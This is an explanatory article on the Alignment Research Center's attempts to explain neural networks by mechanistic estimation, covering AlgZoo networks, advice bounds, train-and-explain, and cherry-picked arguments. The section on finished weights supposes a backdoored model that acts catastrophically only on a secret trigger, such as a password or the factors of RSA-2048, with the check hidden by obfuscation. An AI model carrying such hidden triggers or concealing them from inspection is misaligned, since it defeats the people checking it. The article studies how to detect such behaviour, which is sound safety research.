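|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of many random planes | None | Roughly matches sampling |
| Share of TRUE-or-FALSE assignments that satisfy a random list of three-part conditions | None | Roughly matches sampling |
| Permanent (a sum over all ways of pairing rows with columns) of a random table of 0s and 1s | None | Behind sampling |
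| Average output of a wide random MLP | None | Theorems for polynomial activation functions |
| Average output of a very wide two-layer network with a trained second layer | Tables of coefficients | Unfinished when ARC described it in 2025 |

Only the last problem tests the claim about the length of explanations. When training can choose the second layer freely, the important relations between neurons may involve large groups, so cumulant propagation can discard them. ARC instead uses π to supply tables of coefficients describing the function the network computes. These fit within the size limit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the equivalent number of samples. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these tables, and ARC had found an efficient way to do this only in some cases.

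A counterexample to the principle would be a network whose average can be estimated well by sampling, but not by any mechanistic estimator given advice of the permitted size. Proving that a network is a counterexample would require a definition of "mechanistic". Until there is one, ARC can answer any failure by saying that π left out part of the structure, which it expects to be the only reason an estimator can do worse than sampling. Repeated failure on simple problems could still make the principle less believable. Random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, would be a harder test. They can run arbitrary programs, so ARC expects interesting structure to arise in them by chance far more often than in random MLPs.

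Even if the principle is true, it guarantees little about rare events, as *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained* points out. The principle limits only the absolute error, so when an output is too rare for sampling to detect, an estimator that always returns zero stays within the limit without using any explanation.

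## What it takes to find an explanation and to trust it

Every network might have a short explanation that nobody can find. ARC has looked for explanations of networks far smaller than any language model, and so far it has succeeded only with the smallest of these.

### Networks small enough to study by hand

The networks in *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the longest on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a small memory after each. If h is the memory (a list of d values) and x is the next number, the update is

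new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x),

where W is a d-by-d table of weights and u is a list of d weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

For ARC, explaining such a network means mechanistically estimating its accuracy on random inputs. The usual test is whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Surprise accounting gives a stricter test, by which ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

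The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and picks the second-largest, and it is wrong on about one input in 13,000. ARC also wrote a version by hand that is never wrong, in which every weight is 1 or −1. After this version reads the first number, x₀, one neuron holds x₀ if it is positive, and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. After it reads the second number, x₁, the neurons hold x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the inputs 0.3 and 0.8, the neurons end at 0.5 and 0, so the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the network correctly picks the first number.

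The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, where x₀ and x₁ can be equal, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge between its dividing line and the correct one. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

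The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right on 98.5% of inputs. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates roughly match the results of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than in the first case. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

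Checking regions doesn't require a proof, but it has the same problem as brute-force proof. It doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. The total surprise of the checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, and the checks would take longer than sampling.

### The 432-parameter network

The network that ARC could not fully explain has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right on 95.3% of inputs. Researchers looked for neurons with a recognizable function and found two, neurons 2 and 4, whose values always add up to the largest number read so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' old values, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. For the inputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the values of neurons 2 and 4 are (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0), then (0.5, 0.4).

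Three other neurons use this pair to compute the largest number with one position left out. This helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC built on this idea to design a separate network of 22 neurons that reaches 99% accuracy, but it can't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its design. ARC has described only five of the 16 trained neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. The five descriptions are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how the approximation errors affect the answer.

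ARC therefore knows a lot about how the network works but can't turn this knowledge into a good estimate of its accuracy. Sampling is hard to match on a network this small because one run takes only about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about 3 million and measure the accuracy to within roughly 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to do as well mechanistically with the same amount of computation. They have to test their method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, since a single estimate could be close by luck. ARC says it would consider success on most of the larger *AlgZoo* networks a major research breakthrough.

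Readers who took up the challenge have described what several more neurons do, partly by running the network and fitting patterns to its memory. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive those patterns from the weights. None of the later posts listed on ARC's blog reports a solution.

The networks don't depend on any facts about the outside world, so such facts can't explain these failures. The size of the explanation isn't the difficulty either, since 432 numbers fit on a page. ARC sees the hand analysis as a warm-up and wants an algorithm to do this work.

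### One trained layer

ARC has a partial answer for the two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. The network has n₀ inputs, a very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons and one output. The weights into the hidden layer are random. The n₁ weights out of it can take any values, including those training would choose. Since there are n₁ trained weights, the matching sampling principle allows advice of about n₁ numbers.

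In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center considers the output neuron's value before its activation function, which a polynomial in the inputs can approximate well. The polynomial's coefficients fill a series of tables. The first has one entry for each input, the second has one for each pair of inputs, the third has one for each group of three, and so on. These tables are the advice, and with 100 inputs the first three have 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 entries.

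The tables fit within the limit on advice only if the estimate has to match the accuracy of fewer than about n₁ samples. With a million hidden neurons, tables within the limit can't bring the error below about a thousandth of the output's usual spread.

The estimator must then sum infinite series for the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the total, and each term combines copies of the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to add up enough terms by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for a quick way to recognize which terms are too small to matter. It also warned that the finished algorithm will probably be complex, which might make it slower than sampling in practice.

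ARC says the result would cover a narrow case. It leaves out deeper networks, networks with several trained layers, hidden layers of ordinary width and other kinds of input. But it is the only case so far in which ARC has said what the advice for a trained network should contain and how large it may be.

### What finished weights may not reveal

For *AlgZoo*, researchers studied the weights after training had ended. Cryptography gives a reason to think that this can't always work. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code except what running it would show. The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, such an observer can't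 tell which of them the rewritten code came from. If someone could rewrite a network's weights this way, the researcher says, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case.

Suppose a program outputs 1 on every input, and someone obfuscates it. Sampling still gives the right average, but a mechanistic estimate has to be based on the reason the output is always 1, which is no longer visible in the code. A short explanation still exists, but only the person who obfuscated the program knows it.

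The same obstacle would stop a search for proofs, and giving up proof doesn't remove it. Suppose program A never gives a harmful answer, and program B gives one only if the input is a long random password that nobody could guess. If no efficient method can tell the obfuscated versions of A and B apart, then no efficient method can find a proof that A is safe, even if a compact one exists. Such a method would also tell the programs apart, because B isn't safe and so has no such proof.

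Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces weights like these, and cryptographers designed obfuscation to hide things. ARC considers the possibility because it wants methods that would work even in the worst case.

ARC also gives the milder example of a model that behaves catastrophically only if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. Nobody has factored this published 617-digit number, so no tester can produce that input. But if the part of the network that checks for the factors is recognizable, an explanation could describe it without anyone knowing the factors. Obfuscating the weights would hide the check as well.

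### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC proposes building the explanation during training. An algorithm would record each piece of structure as it enters the weights, so there would be no need to recover it later, just as someone who has seen the original program doesn't have to undo the obfuscation.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center turns this into a "train and explain" version of its principle. A training algorithm T takes a random seed, which fixes every random choice made in training, and produces the weights. The conjecture is that every such T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed and produces the advice π in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. With that advice, an estimator should match sampling on average over random seeds and random questions. Because E has the same seed, it can follow every step of T. If T wrote a simple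 program and then obfuscated it, E could keep a copy of the simple program.

If finding an explanation takes as long as training the model, the total compute doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. It is much more compute than Matolcsi described, when the search for explanations was supposed to fit into a small share of the training budget.

The conjecture is only that a suitable E exists for each T, and it doesn't include a method for constructing E. For example, T might copy into the weights a program that a stranger obfuscated years ago. The conjecture could still be true, because some E contains the stranger's original program, but the person training the network doesn't have that program. In practice, ARC needs a general recipe for writing E for the training methods that developers use. The recipe also can't be used to explain a model trained earlier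 if nobody kept a full record of its training.

So far, there is very little evidence for this approach. For random networks, T returns random weights, so E has nothing to record and the advice is empty. For the network with one trained layer, ARC believes that E could learn the coefficient tables while gradient descent adjusts the weights, but it had not published a proof or an experiment when it described the idea. ARC has solved the problem about random planes, but it doesn't yet know how to build the explanation if training chooses the planes, or whether one is needed.

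E might record what it finds by compressing the weights. Its advice would be a program, significantly shorter than the weights, that rebuilds them quickly. ARC would first design an estimator that works without advice on any network that has no such program, on the theory that such a network has no structure to explain. For other networks, it would run the same estimator on the short program. ARC says it is unclear whether E would have enough time to find the short program while T is finding the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests that this program may be closely related to a record of how training built the network, but adds that ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

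### Advice that nobody has to check

Anyone who receives a proof can check it. In the proofs about group-operation networks, a false interpretation of the weights could only lower the bound. ARC's estimator can accept the advice without checking it, and false advice can move the estimate in either direction.

Requiring checkable advice would add a factor of |θ|, the size of the weights, to the time limit. The reason is clearest in the Alignment Research Center's example in which each setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function. If the weights take up 100 bits, there are 2^100 such functions. The most extreme of them has an average about 12 times further from the expected value than is typical, so an estimate that ignores this has a squared error about 140 times larger than usual. This ratio grows in proportion to the number of bits. An estimator that can't rely on a statement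 that someone picked an extreme function has to check more inputs instead, which takes about |θ| times as much computation.

If the training algorithm tried many settings and kept the strangest, a monitor that observed this could report it in one unchecked line. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the guarantee is about the procedure. If E produces good advice on average over random seeds, then its estimates are accurate on average, even if no one can check a particular piece of advice.

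This guarantee is more useful to a developer who ran E than to a regulator or customer who receives the weights and the advice from someone else, since they can't tell from the file whether an unmodified E produced the advice. If the developer also discloses the seed, the training data and both algorithms, outsiders can repeat the run and compare the results, but this takes as much computation as the original training.

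Compression would make part of the advice checkable, because an estimator can run the short program and confirm that it rebuilds the weights exactly. This shows that the description is true, but not that it is complete. The short program may itself have structure that nobody has noticed, in which case the estimate could still be wrong.

### True arguments that mislead

Advice can also mislead when every statement in it is true. In the invented network with 100 parts that each misfire on 1% of inputs, suppose that fifty parts always misfire together and that no two of the other fifty ever misfire on the same input. The true accuracy is then between 49% and 50%. The table shows what follows if an explanation mentions only some of these facts.

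| What the explanation mentions | Heuristic estimate | Best provable bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 0% |
| The fifty that misfire together | 60% | 49% |
| The fifty that never overlap | 30% | 0% |
| Both | 49.5% | 49% |

Someone who wants the network to look good can mention the first group and leave out the second. This moves the estimate from 37%, which is too low, to 60%, about ten points too high. The proven bounds in the last column are all valid, however selectively the prover reports the facts, because omitting facts can only weaken a proven bound.

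In 2022, Christiano and colleagues posed their main open problem, which was to find an estimator that accepts intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence but isn't fooled by spurious arguments. In their 2024 paper on the law of iterated expectations, they still list cherry-picked arguments as an unsolved challenge and add that surprise accounting wouldn't prevent an estimator from being fooled. Surprise accounting grades an explanation by comparing it with the network's actual behavior, which people don't know when they need an estimate.

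The 2024 paper starts from the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If a forecaster expects to raise tomorrow's forecast, she should raise today's instead. For estimators, the rule is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it. Given only the arguments in Π′, the best guess of what the estimate will be after seeing all of Π should equal the current estimate. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation.

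Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Under the rule, before the digit for 102 is calculated, the expected value of the next estimate should also be 90.5. That digit is 4, which returns the estimate to 90.

The rule doesn't prevent cherry-picking. The true sum is 78. Someone who calculates all 20 digits but reports only the nine that are 5 or higher will move the estimate to 109.5, and someone who reports only the other 11 will move it to 58.5, even though every reported digit is correct. The rule covers arguments chosen without regard to their effect, but these people chose theirs after seeing the results.

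A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates from some or all of the same arguments not help predict its error. Because both conditions concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing questions about itself and giving the required answer, without getting better at anything else. The conditions also don't determine how it should answer ordinary questions.

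### Combining honest arguments

To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with a real average over many problems. The errors would then have to be unrelated to every simple quantity calculated in any of the arguments. This was very hard to achieve, even with arguments that were not meant to mislead.

One of their test problems is the average product of several related quantities that follow bell curves. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, which comes to about 655 million terms for 20 quantities. Some large groups of terms are easy to add up, and each partial sum is a reasonable argument about the total. The best way to combine two partial sums is to give each a weight. The researchers proved that calculating the right weights is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a circuit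 can ever output TRUE. They don't know how to find even approximately correct weights, though they aren't confident that it is impossible.

Another problem is estimating the permanent of a table of numbers. For a two-by-two table, the permanent is the top-left entry times the bottom-right, plus the top-right times the bottom-left. Simple estimates use the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. If the entries come from a standard bell curve, the weighted combination of these estimates with the smallest average squared error has weights of 0.8 for rows, 0.8 for columns and −0.4 for the grand total. For a table with a single 1 and three 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the grand-total estimate is 0.125. The combined estimate is therefore −0.05, even though the permanent of a table with no negative entries can't be negative.

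An estimate may be unreasonable at first, but an argument that points out the mistake should be able to correct it. Christiano and colleagues knew of no natural way to make this correction while keeping the errors unpredictable. They rejected the averaged version of their principle and left open how to state the principle properly.

So even if no one is trying to mislead it, the estimator may need a lot of time to combine many short arguments, or it may combine them badly and leave an error. The advice for a network would contain a vast number of such arguments.

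### Errors that nobody notices

A checked proof can't give a bound above the true score, as long as the checker works and the theorem describes the network people actually run. A bad proof just gives a low bound, which can be informative, as it was for the 45 group-operation networks that didn't fit the explanation.

A wrong estimate looks like any other estimate. In the contest on random networks, participants could tell that a careful method was overestimating only by comparing its estimates with accurate averages from sampling.

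The researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example from number theory. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. We would naturally start by estimating half. If we then factor a million of the numbers, a mechanistic estimator corrects the total for those and still assumes that the rest split evenly. This relies on the overall share being close to half, which mathematicians have proved, and on whether one number has an even count being unrelated to whether another does, which they haven't proved. The researcher accepts that such an estimator could perform terribly. ARC claims that if the unproved assumption fails, some argument would correct the estimate, but the estimator will give the same answer until someone supplies that argument.

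Sampling can expose such a mistake only if the behavior is common, and even then it won't show what the explanation left out. A developer might test the estimator on common outputs and then trust it on rare ones, but this assumes that its errors are similar on outputs too rare to sample. ARC's methods are meant to avoid this kind of assumption about the network itself. A theorem about the estimator's average error would remove the need for this assumption, but the theorems ARC has proved for neural networks cover only random weights.
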